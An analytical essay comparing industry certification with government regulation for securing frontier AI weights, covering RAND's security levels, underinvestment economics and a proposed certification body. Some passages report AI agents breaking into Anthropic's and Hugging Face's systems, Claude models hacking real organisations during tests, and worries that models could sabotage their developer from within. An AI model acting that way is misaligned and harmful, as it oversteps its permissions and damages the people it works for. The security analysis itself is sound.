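# Industry Certification or Government Regulation for Frontier AI Security

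## What has to be secured, and how well do AI developers secure it?

Frontier AI security means protecting the most capable AI models, and the machines, buildings and people around them, against theft, tampering and misuse by intruders or insiders. A handful of companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, build such models, and criminals and foreign intelligence services have reasons to break in. People disagree about who should make the companies defend themselves properly. Some favour a voluntary, industry-run certification scheme, while others want legally binding rules.

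Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a company meets a stated standard, and the body can withdraw it. For example, a kosher agency inspects a biscuit factory, lets the baker print its symbol on the packet, and withdraws the symbol if the baker switches to a forbidden ingredient. Accreditation is the approval of the certifiers themselves. A British garage, for instance, needs a government agency's approval before it can issue the annual roadworthiness certificate for cars. Under self-regulation, companies write and enforce their own rules without legal force, as American film studios do with their trade association's age ratings. Under co-regulation, a government agency approves or backs the industry's rules. The British advertising industry's own watchdog, for example, handles complaints about television commercials with the backing of Ofcom, the state broadcasting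 regulator. Regulation is law that binds a company whether or not the company agreed to it, which is why a health inspector can close a restaurant kitchen over the owner's objections. Certification can be used under self-regulation, co-regulation or regulation, and it can be optional, like the kosher symbol, or compulsory, like the roadworthiness certificate.

### Model weights

A large language model consists mostly of numbers. The developer starts with arbitrary values, runs enormous amounts of text through the model, and adjusts the numbers a little at a time until the model predicts the text well. The finished numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a file that anyone with the right access can copy.

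A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training it and pays only to run it. RAND (2024), a report by the American nonprofit research organisation on protecting weights from theft, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The thief also needs the architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

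Whoever steals a model can also use it without the developer's safeguards. Before release, developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the effects of this training are stored in the weights with everything else the model has learned. In *Security*, a talk, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a cross-industry task force on protecting AI data centres, warned that whoever steals the weights can remove this training. The developer's other protections, such as monitoring what users ask and closing abusers' accounts, run on its own servers and don't apply to a stolen copy. No one can recall the file once it has spread. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

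Model weights are large, which helps the defender. Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, an essay written soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, assumes a model with a trillion parameters (the learned numbers) and estimates a file of a few terabytes. At two bytes per parameter, the file is two terabytes. It would cross a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in under three minutes, but would take about six months if engineers limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second. Almost nobody needs the raw file. Customers and most of the developer's own researchers only send the model questions and read the answers, so a company can in principle lock the weights away and still sell the product.

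### What else an attacker might want

Training methods are much harder to guard than model weights. An improvement to an algorithm may be only a few lines of code, and an engineer can take it to a new employer without taking any documents. Brundage concludes that protecting a large share of these secrets would cost too much and that effort should go to the weights. Thiergart worries about them more, because a rival could use them to speed up its research and a saboteur could use them to find where to strike. Both agree that the methods are harder to protect than the weights. Their disagreement matters for any standard, since rules written to protect one large file will do little to protect ideas that employees can share in conversation.

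Training data is less valuable to steal, according to RAND, because developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from brokers who also sell to others. But someone who can alter the data or the weights can damage a model without stealing anything, and Thiergart argues that covert sabotage could waste a great deal of a developer's time and computing power before anyone noticed. Data centres, customer records, product plans and source code are also targets.

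An attacker can also imitate a model without breaking in. In distillation, someone asks a model many questions and trains a second model on the answers. Brundage notes that this is awkward to defend against because most defences make the product less useful to paying customers.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, among them government security staff and employees of frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, tampered hardware and armed break-ins. One tool, a USB cable sold to the public for $180, gives its owner full remote control of a device. RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, and the experts scored how feasible each attack was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each security level is the protection needed to stop the corresponding class.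 RAND assigns each defensive measure to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it blocks.

SL1 protects against amateurs and corresponds to an average technology company that uses only common security tools, such as routine software updates. SL2 protects against opportunistic professional hackers who invest little in any one target. Typical defences around this level include two-factor sign-in and company-issued phones, and Brundage remarks that staff find even these annoying.

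SL3 should stop organised crime groups and a company's own disgruntled employees. One RAND measure at this level is a copy-resistant interface, which lets staff use a model without being able to copy the whole file. Reducing the number of people who can access the weights serves the same purpose.

SL4 means protection against the routine operations of a leading state cyber agency. Brundage's sketch of good weight protection gives an idea of the effort involved. Several people must sign off before any weights leave the data centre, and the chips keep the weights encrypted even while calculating with them. Brundage reported that the available versions of the second technique, known as confidential computing, could not yet handle models of commercial size.

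SL5 is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. Thiergart expects it to involve air-gapping (physically separating a network from the internet) and much simpler systems, because every added component gives attackers another possible way in. It would take government help as well as industry effort. Whether a company could still serve customers from an SL5 system is an open research question.

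The scale's lower levels have firmer support than its upper levels. RAND's experts largely agreed about what weak attackers can do but disagreed much more about states, whose operations mostly stay secret. Because of that secrecy, RAND thinks its scores may well be too low. Still, the five levels give companies and officials a shared way to specify how much protection they mean, and groups drafting security standards have built on them.

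### Where the developers stand

No developer publishes its security level. In the best-known estimate, from a talk posted on 30 May 2025, Thiergart said that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, a few of the most advanced were perhaps starting on parts of SL4, and some were still much lower. Thiergart called this a personal estimate. Thiergart deals with the companies' security staff, but also belongs to a task force that exists to bring SL5 within reach, which may bias the estimate towards alarm. Thiergart's example is harder to dismiss. Google is reputed to be one of the more secure companies in the industry, yet one of its engineers left with more than 500 documents about chip design.

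*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) gave a harsher verdict the same year, comparing the leading developers' security to Swiss cheese. It relies on an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which had unusual access to the industry. Gladstone described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre, and a method of reconstructing a small model's architecture from the power consumption of the hardware running it. Arnold, a political scientist, is arguing for government-audited data centres and security clearances, and selects evidence that supports them. Still, his verdict is broadly compatible with the milder one, since a company between SL2 and SL3 has decent defences against criminals but many weaknesses that a state agency could exploit.

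Several companies have promised, in published frameworks, to tie safety requirements, including security, to what a model can do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both first appeared in 2023. Brundage found in early 2025 that some companies admitted they were not ready to defend against skilled state attackers but said they were working towards it, while others did not even aspire to it. The companies were tightening security gradually, as far as each thought competition with the others allowed.

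Defences that earned an SL3 when RAND's experts gave their scores may not earn it now, because RAND defined the levels by the attackers they must withstand, and attackers have improved. About a week before Thiergart's talk, someone used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude Code programming tool against roughly 30 organisations (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

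The models may also become an insider threat. Thiergart urged developers to treat them as a new kind of insider, and later evidence supports this advice. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had hacked real organisations in three incidents during the company's own tests.

### Two incidents in October 2026

AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) run by the security start-up Cathedral found a way into Anthropic's internal business systems in under twelve hours. Four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency founded Cathedral in 2026, and it was working under an Anthropic programme that invites outsiders to look for flaws in the company's systems. Chowdhary reports that the agents got in through other companies' software for administration, sales, personnel and IT. They reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts,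 and messages in which staff discussed Anthropic's advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed the entry but disputed its importance. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the fullest summary of its account. Anthropic said the systems held some business contact details for customers and partners and some basic account records. It said Cathedral did not reach customers' messages to Claude, Claude's replies, the code of the AI systems or the model weights. According to Anthropic, Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking the programme's rules and not disclosing everything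 it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice.

Both companies have a commercial interest in their version of events. Cathedral, which investors value at $1.4 billion, sells protection against this kind of attack (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*), and Anthropic has customers to reassure. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the software company Cognition, read Cathedral's draft report at the Washington Post's invitation. He considered the problem significant, said that every company struggles with the outside software it connects to its systems, and thought Anthropic could have managed it better. His assessment seems fair. The failed direct attempts count in favour of Anthropic's inner defences, but Cathedral also says it held back on purpose, and a foreign intelligence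 service inside the same systems would have had no reason for such restraint.

In the other incident, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco on 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI traced it to one of its own engineers, fired the engineer and called in the FBI. The engineer was arrested on 9 October. According to the complaint, as reported in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the engineer was near the room half a dozen times in September and had no authority to enter it. The room had no camera at the time. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. The complaint does not say what the recordings were for.

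The engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison (凤凰网, *OpenAI会议室窃听案*, 2026), and was free on bond by 25 November (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026). Whatever the court decides, somebody got a recorder into the room, and it was there for about two days before staff found it. The Justice Department said the room regularly hosted talks about proprietary research and dealings with governments (Kanchwala, *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*, 2026). Securing the model weights would not have kept those conversations private.

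## Why would a developer spend too little on security?

A developer whose security lies between SL2 and SL3 may be spending an amount that makes sense for its owners but is too low for everyone else. Other people bear part of the damage when someone steals a model, and rivals can get ahead while the developer spends time on security.

### Losses that fall on other people

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published a widely used model of how much a company should spend on information security. In the model, z is the amount the company spends, S(z) is the chance of a breach at that level of spending, and L is the loss the company itself would bear. The company chooses z to minimize z + S(z)L, its spending plus its expected loss. No amount of money reduces S(z) to zero, and each extra million buys less protection than the one before. The company should therefore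 stop once another million would prevent less than a million of expected loss.

For the kinds of curve Gordon and Loeb used to relate security spending to risk, a company's best level of spending never exceeds about 37% of the loss it would expect if it spent nothing. They also found that a company can be right to spend little on its most exposed assets if spending barely lowers the risk to them. A developer that can't afford to stop elite state hackers might likewise see partial defenses against them as a waste of money.

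In 2015 Gordon, Loeb and two co-authors added external costs, the harm that a company's security failure does to others. The calculation for society has the same form, except that L includes everyone's losses. They showed that external costs justify extra spending of at most about 37% of the expected external loss, so even a serious danger to the public doesn't justify an unlimited budget.

An invented example, in millions of dollars, shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a company that spends z on security has a probability S(z) = 0.1/(0.01z + 1) of a breach, which is 10% if it spends nothing and 5% if it spends 100. A breach would cost the company 10,000 in lost sales, repairs and lawsuits, and would cost other people 90,000, for a total of 100,000.

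At any level of spending z, one more million lowers the expected loss by 0.001L/(0.01z + 1)². The best level of spending is where this reduction equals one million, which gives 0.01z + 1 = √(0.001L). With L = 10,000, the square root is about 3.16, so the company spends about 216 million. With L = 100,000, the square root is 10, and the right spending is 900 million.

| | Company decides for itself | Best for society |
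|---|---|---|
| Spending on security | 216 | 900 |
| Chance of a breach | 3.2% | 1% |
| Company's spending plus its own expected loss | 532 | 1,000 |
| Expected loss to other people | 2,846 | 900 |

If the company were required to spend 900 on security, it would pay 684 more and get back 216 through smaller expected losses, a net cost of about 468. Other people would gain about 1,946, roughly four times that cost, but the company has no reason of its own to spend the extra money.

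Nobody knows the real curve for a frontier developer, least of all against state attackers. The invented figures affect how much a company underspends, but a company that counts only its own losses will spend too little whenever more spending would lower the risk and outsiders bear part of the loss.

Several features of AI probably widen the gap. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a company can't pay out more than it owns, so it may give too little weight to disasters whose damage would exceed that amount. Most customers can't judge how safe a complex AI system is, which makes it hard for them to reward careful developers by paying them more. The developer may also misjudge the system's safety, and an overconfident company will spend too little even to serve its own interests.

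### What rivals are expected to do

Security also slows development. Experiments take longer if a second person has to check every command that touches the weights, or if researchers have to work without the internet. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, describe how this can start a race to the bottom. One company cuts its spending on safety and security to release sooner. Its rivals then expect to fall behind, so they cut theirs too. The companies end up in much the same order as before, but with riskier systems.

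The argument assumes that being first is worth a lot. The paper concedes that it may not be, since a late entrant can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes. Drug companies also gain from speed, yet they don't race each other to the bottom on safety. The paper's most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and the market make selling unsafe products expensive.

Whether a certificate can stop such a race depends on what a company would do if it knew its rivals were protecting their models properly. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would still cut its own security, because it does better by cutting whatever the others do. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, it would rather match them, and would cut only if it feared that they would cut theirs. The payoffs below are again invented and show one company's result in each case, with higher numbers being better.

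| | Both protect | This company cuts, the rival protects | This company protects, the rival cuts | Both cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Assurance game | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Let t be the company's estimate of the chance that its rival protects. In the assurance game, protecting earns 4t on average and cutting earns 3t + 2(1 − t), so protecting is better once t exceeds two-thirds. A credible certificate can raise t above that threshold, and each company then prefers to protect its model, so no penalty is needed.

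In the prisoner's dilemma, if t is the probability that the rival protects, protecting earns 3t and cutting earns 3t + 1. Cutting is always better by one point, even if the company is certain that its rival is protecting, so reliable information about the rival doesn't help. Only a sanction that takes away more than one point will change the company's choice.

Real companies deal with each other for years, which makes cooperation easier. Askell and colleagues note that a repeated prisoner's dilemma can resemble an assurance game, because a company that cuts security today can expect the others to retaliate. But rivals can retaliate only against cuts they notice. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows developers' safety practices, argues that a company can't simply demonstrate its level of security, so each will reasonably suspect the others of cutting corners. Repetition also helps less if AI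 improves so fast that a single lead decides the contest.

Both games assume that the companies themselves are worse off when everyone cuts security spending. That may not be true if the harm falls almost entirely on outsiders. In the worked example, every company that drops from 900 to 216 saves 468, and if they all do it, none falls behind. The companies would then have no dispute to settle among themselves and no reason to insist on 900 in a scheme they ran. An industry body can be expected to correct the harm that its members do to one another, such as a scandal at one company that turns customers and politicians against all of them. People outside the industry need a say in correcting the harm its members do to everyone else.

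### How large a penalty has to be

Consider a certified company that is thinking of quietly dropping back from the required spending to the amount it would choose for itself. It would save g, the net saving after allowing for its own higher risk of a breach. It would also gain s, the value of the time it frees by cutting corners. The auditors catch it with probability p, and losing the certificate then costs it D. On average, cheating brings in g + s − p × D. The company has no financial reason to cheat if

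p × D ≥ g + s.

In the worked example, g is $468 million. If the time is worth $500 million and the auditors have a 50% chance of catching the company, D must be at least $968 million/0.5, or about $1.94 billion. This is more than twice the security budget the standard requires.

Better audits lower the required D. It is 9,680, almost as much as the breach would cost the company, if the chance of detection is 10%, and about 1,080 if the chance is 90%. Even certain detection requires a D of 968, so better audits can't deter underspending if a company loses little by losing its certificate. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), expects an industry-led scheme to rely on the embarrassment of being uncertified, which it considers a weak incentive. A larger D would have to come from customers, insurers or governments that refuse to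 deal with uncertified companies, or from legal fines.

The condition doesn't account for a company that follows most of the rules and cuts spending only where auditors rarely look and p is far below the average. A company that thinks it is months away from a decisive lead may also care little about losing its certificate next year. The value of s also changes over time. Askell and colleagues expect the temptation to be strongest when the leading companies are close together, so a penalty that works in one year may be too small in the next.

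Developers don't publish a value for s, but OpenAI gave some idea of it in August 2026. A month earlier, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then isolated its research machines more strictly from the internet and from each other, and reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Monitoring a model added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run it. Much of this work was meant to contain OpenAI's own models rather than keep thieves out, so it measures s only indirectly. But the same isolation would also hinder a thief, and it would still delay research if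 that were its only purpose.

### What the companies' policies say about rivals

The leading developers acknowledge in their own safety policies that their safeguards depend partly on what competitors do.

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends a security level for each dangerous capability a model might reach. The levels follow RAND's. The framework recommends "Security Level 2+", meaning SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-funded criminals, for a model that could greatly help with chemical, biological or computer attacks. It recommends Level 3 once models have substantially accelerated AI research, and Level 4 once they can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI.

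Google DeepMind may also judge its security adequate if it matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models. It may lower a recommended level if publicly available models with similar abilities have weaker protection. It recommends Level 4 with the proviso that the whole field must adopt it. An older version, which AI Lab Watch quotes, said that Google DeepMind's adoption of its protocols "may depend on" whether others adopted similar ones. The current overview no longer has that sentence, but its test for adequate security still includes the comparison with other developers.

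These clauses have a reasonable basis, since securing one model prevents little harm if a thief can take an equally capable one from a careless competitor. But if every company argues this way, each can use the others' weak security to justify its own, and none has to improve first.

OpenAI's clause is narrower. In April 2025 OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Even then, it would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The clause's weakness is that no outsider has to agree. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can accept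 or reject the advice of an internal safety group, with a board committee overseeing the decision. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, so the clause may not survive in this form.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it replaced what its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The new policy separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), attributes the change to a "collective action problem", in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if careful developers stopped while others carried on. It recommends security roughly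 in line with SL4 for the industry, but Anthropic says it can't promise to follow that recommendation alone. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

This was less of a break than it may seem. The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions had always let the company revise key commitments if others didn't match them. The company gave up a promise about future models, but GovAI, a research institute whose first reaction to the new policy was rather negative, stresses in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards.

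Taken at face value, all three policies describe an assurance game. They provide for weaker safeguards when rivals are careless, but not when rivals are careful. Anthropic also promises that if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show it has contained the catastrophic risks, it will match or exceed their overall safety, and delay its own models until it does. Credible certificates could supply some of that evidence. On this reading, a scheme with modest penalties might achieve a lot.

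I would not rely too heavily on that reading, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would publish much the same words rather than announce that it planned to cheat while its rivals complied. AI Lab Watch describes incentives closer to a prisoner's dilemma, at least at SL5, the top level of RAND's scale. SL5 would slow development and make any company that adopted it alone less competitive, so the companies aren't planning it. A scheme's designers would be safer assuming that they need sanctions.

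### Anthropic's change to its ASL-3 standard

ASL-3 is a set of safeguards that Anthropic defined for models with certain dangerous abilities, and it is different from RAND's SL3. The security safeguards are meant to protect the model weights against most attackers, but not against state programmes that specifically target the company, or against a handful of groups with similar means.

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but now excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. The latter category covers people who can request access to systems that process the weights. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Anthropic (2026) calls the amendment a "minor revision" in its log of policy versions.

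Anthropic based its explanation on the particular dangers that ASL-3 addresses. One is that many people might get help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic argued that this was more likely to come from a widely shared trick for getting past a model's refusals than from theft, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. Another danger comes from models that can do the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic worried that these models might sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require anyone to steal them.

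AI Lab Watch presumes that Anthropic had to meet the standard and couldn't meet the old version. It adds that the exception probably covers many employees. It also argues that a company vulnerable to its insiders is vulnerable to many outsiders, because outsiders often get in by hacking an employee.

The timing fits that suspicion without proving it. Anthropic published the change and gave its reasons, which a company trying to hide a failure might have avoided. *Activating ASL3 protections* also says that Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution, before it was sure the model needed it. The explanation is reasonable, but it covers only the dangers the company had chosen to list, and a thief would still have a stolen file when someone found a new use for it. Anthropic didn't mention competitors, so the episode is weak evidence about rivalry in particular. It is better evidence that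 a company that writes its own standard can change it the week before it has to meet it, and that outsiders then can't tell whether the old standard was wrong or merely inconvenient.

### Don't developers already want to protect their property?

A developer has many reasons to protect its models even if no one requires it to. Models are expensive to train, and the company's value depends on having something that others lack. Askell and colleagues add that customers prefer safe products, and that a failure damages a company's reputation and invites lawsuits and heavier regulation. Companies also employ people who care how their work affects the world.

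The Gordon-Loeb model already includes most of this. All these losses belong in L, and their effect depends on their share of the total loss. If the company in the worked example bore half of the 100,000 loss instead of a tenth, it would spend about 607 without any outside pressure, which is two-thirds of the ideal amount, and the chance of a breach would be 1.4%. The case for intervening is therefore weak where a developer bears most of the harm itself.

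A developer may spend too little on security because it can't bear most of the harm from the worst thefts. Anthropic's policy is concerned with weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, and no company could pay for that. The developer's own loss may also be smaller than the cost of training the model, because a thief only takes a copy. If a foreign intelligence service steals the model and doesn't compete for customers, the developer can keep selling it. A theft by a commercial rival hurts the developer much more, but some of that loss is the rival's gain, so society as a whole may lose little. Self-interest could therefore make companies spend too much on keeping secrets from one another and too little on stopping the thieves who would do the most damage.

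Experience in other industries also suggests that market forces alone lead companies to spend too little on security. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies that set up these regimes believed that the market hadn't produced adequate protection, even though a chemical company, for example, has strong reasons to prevent an attack on its plant. This evidence isn't decisive, because the founders' beliefs don't establish what would have happened without the regimes.

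The best evidence against this view is that developers have sometimes accepted large costs on their own, as OpenAI did when it slowed down in 2026. The company told Axios that the new measures weren't simply a reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. It had also found early signs that its forthcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. Still, OpenAI acted after an embarrassing failure, when a company can most easily see its own expected losses.

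Anthropic's record suggests that self-interest leads a developer to adopt some safeguards but not the strongest ones. In February, Anthropic (2026) said it had put ASL-3 in place on its own "at reasonable costs", but that stronger safeguards, such as SL5, might prove impossible without collective action. A company has an interest in saying that it can't do more alone, but the claim fits the other evidence. Developers will pay for defences against ordinary criminals because they threaten the business. Defences against the most capable states cost far more and protect other people as much as the company, and no developer has promised to build them regardless of what its rivals do.

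## How would an industry certification scheme work?

A certificate will change what developers do only if it gives each of them good evidence about the others' security, and if losing it would hurt a developer more than skimping on security would help. In 2025 Mitch and colleagues sketched a scheme that the AI industry would run through a new body, the Frontier AI Security Standards Organization, or FASSO. FASSO is only a proposal, but it draws on the seven American security regimes they had studied and is detailed enough to show where such a scheme could fail.

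### The four parts of a scheme

The study concluded that a scheme needs someone able to run it, requirements to meet, a way to check compliance and a way to enforce it. Where a regime was weak in any of these, its members' security had more gaps.

Four committees would run FASSO. A standards committee would write and update the requirements, and a certification committee would read the audit results and decide who passes. A neutral panel would settle disputes between developers and auditors. A credentialing committee would accredit the auditors and the companies' compliance officers. Developers and security experts would sit on the committees, and government officials would attend without a vote.

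The design doesn't set how many votes each group gets, which matters most on the certification committee. If developers hold the majority there, a company's competitors decide whether it keeps its certificate. They might fail it to gain an advantage, or pass it in the hope of leniency in their own upcoming audits.

Every member would have to meet the same requirements. FASSO could take many of them from RAND's five-level scale and from SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A control is a single safeguard, such as requiring two people to approve a sensitive action.

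To check compliance, FASSO would combine each company's self-assessment with an outside audit, regular scans for known weaknesses, and incident reports. Self-assessment alone is not enough. When Pentagon auditors checked a sample of defence contractors in 2019, they found that companies which had vouched for their own security lacked basic measures such as multi-factor sign-in. An outside audit is more reliable if the auditor is independent, which is hard to ensure when the developer pays.

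The regimes in the study enforced their rules through fines, bad publicity, or the loss of a privilege such as a licence or a government contract. They used these powers sparingly, mainly to get problems fixed. FASSO could withdraw a certificate and publish the reasons, but its design includes no fines.

### One developer's path through FASSO

Suppose a company called Larch wants a certificate for its newest model. Larch and the details of its audits are invented, but the steps come from FASSO's design.

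Larch joins, registers the model, and submits technical details, security documents and a self-assessment. FASSO checks that the papers are complete and that Larch seems to meet the basic requirements. Registration lets the audit begin, but it isn't yet a certificate.

An accredited auditor reads access logs, interviews engineers and tests the controls. Suppose a developer called Larch reports that 40 people can reach its model weights, but the auditor counts 65 accounts because Larch never closed the accounts of contractors who had left. Larch argues that ten of the extra accounts open only an obsolete model, and the dispute panel agrees. The certification committee tells Larch to close the other fifteen and certifies the model once it has done so.

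The model and its status now appear in a public register. Rivals can see that Larch passed, but not how narrowly.

Larch then has to report security incidents and significant changes to the model, and either can trigger another audit. FASSO would need to define "significant" carefully. Developers update their models so often that a broad definition would keep them under permanent audit. A narrow one could leave a certificate valid long after the company had replaced the system the auditor inspected.

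Eight months later Larch moves some of its research to a rented data centre. The next audit finds that researchers there can copy the whole weights file, which the standard forbids. Larch has to carry out a corrective action plan, a list of repairs with a deadline of 90 days, and the committee can send the auditor back to check. Larch puts off the repair to avoid delaying its next model and misses the deadline, so the committee suspends the certificate and publishes a summary of the violation. If Larch still does nothing, the committee decertifies it.

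Larch can keep training and selling models throughout the procedure. The procedure is also slow compared with a theft, which could take minutes. The public summary might help a thief, because it describes a weakness that Larch hasn't fixed. It would be safer to announce the suspension at once and withhold the details until Larch has fixed the weakness.

FASSO's design also leaves unclear whether it certifies models or developers. Developers register individual models, but the sanctions apply to "certified developers". This matters because companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them. If Larch could wait until release to register a model, its most valuable file might stay outside the scheme for months. Requiring developers to register a model before training it would close that gap.

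### What would bind a company that joined by choice?

FASSO is meant to be voluntary to join but binding on members, who agree in advance to follow the standard, cooperate with audits, and accept decisions about certificates, repairs and disputes. If they put this agreement in a contract, FASSO can ask a court to enforce it. The design includes only this agreement and the sanctions already described, but a scheme could add a licensed mark, agreed damages, a bond and terms for leaving.

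A certification mark is a trademark that the certifier owns and lets others use, like the kosher symbol. Larch would need a licence to show the mark on its website, and the licence would end with the certificate. If Larch kept using the mark after that, the scheme could sue for trademark infringement without having to prove how much the broken promise had cost it. Under American law, the owner of a certification mark can lose its registration if it fails to control how others use the mark. It can also lose it for discriminating against a company that meets the standard, which would make it harder for large developers to shut out a small rival.

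With agreed damages, members decide in advance how much a company owes if it breaks the rules. In the earlier worked example, auditors had a 50% chance of catching a cheat, and it took a loss of about $1.94 billion to deter one. If losing the certificate would cost Larch $500 million in business, the damages would have to make up the remaining $1.44 billion.

American courts might refuse to enforce such a sum. They generally enforce agreed damages that reasonably forecast the other party's loss, but not damages meant as punishment. The other party here is the scheme, which would lose some reputation and perhaps some fees if a model were stolen. Most of the harm would fall on people outside the contract.

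English law is more permissive. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge against a driver who had overstayed in a free car park. The operator had lost nothing directly, but the court held that it had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available and that the charge was not out of proportion to that interest. A security scheme could claim a similar interest in keeping its members' models safe, but it would find it much harder to defend a charge of over a billion dollars.

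A bond would make the money easier to collect. Larch would deposit cash or a bank guarantee when it joined, and the scheme would draw on it after the dispute panel confirmed a breach. If a bank charged 2% a year, a guarantee of $1.44 billion would cost about $29 million annually, which is small compared with the $900 million that the standard requires Larch to spend on security in the example. A court could also treat forfeiture of the bond as a punishment, so the legal doubt would remain.

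Neither the damages nor the bond would deter Larch if it could resign the day before a hearing and owe nothing. The contract could therefore require a year's notice, and it could let the scheme hold the bond until a final audit and record in the register that Larch left during an investigation. But a company that is unsure about the scheme may decline to join on those terms, so the founders would have to settle for penalties that enough developers will accept.

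### Should the standard prescribe methods or results?

Security requirements can be prescriptive, specifying what a company must do, or outcome-based, specifying a result and letting the company choose how to achieve it. Mitch and colleagues give the example of sites that hold dangerous chemicals. Requiring a fence at every site may suit an isolated factory, but it makes little sense for a laboratory on an open university campus, where controlling access to the building would be more effective. The American security programme for chemical plants therefore set 18 outcomes, such as deterring theft, and let each plant choose its methods. The payment card industry instead relies on detailed instructions, because the shops and banks in its scheme handle similar data in similar ways.

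A prescriptive rule for AI might limit traffic out of the system that holds the weights to one megabit per second. An auditor could check this quickly. But a thief who compressed a two-terabyte file to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality, could get it out in about six and a half weeks instead of six months. The company would still comply, but the rule would provide much less protection than its writers intended.

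An outcome-based rule might instead require the company to stop a theft before 1% of the weights had left. At the same speed, the company would have about 44 hours to react, or 11 if the thief had compressed the file. This rule covers compression and tricks that nobody has thought of yet. But the auditor has to judge whether the company would notice in time, and two competent auditors might disagree.

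Mitch and colleagues' interviewees were also divided. One security manager found the prescriptive rules for classified information easier to follow because they left little doubt about what to do. Others found such rules too rigid, and one expert warned that companies tick the boxes and assume they are secure. Flexible rules give a company more room to underspend, so reviewers must be able to recognise a weak security plan.

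FASSO's standard would be mostly prescriptive, with alternatives for developers whose systems make a particular control difficult. The payment card scheme allows similar alternatives if a company can show that its own method achieves the same aim. A mostly prescriptive standard suits the basic measures, since there are few frontier developers and they have similar assets to protect. It suits the higher security levels less well, because nobody has settled on the best methods.

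RAND's levels are outcomes, since each specifies which attackers must fail. An auditor can't observe that directly. Skilled testers can disprove a claim to SL4 by breaking in, but if they fail, a state agency with more time and money might still succeed. A sensible standard for the upper levels would combine required measures with repeated attempts to break in, though the certificate would still be only a prediction that the specified attackers would fail.

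### The certificates that developers already hold

Developers already refer to a mix of outside standards. Mitch and colleagues found that the security policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on standards including SP 800-53, RAND's security levels, SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001.

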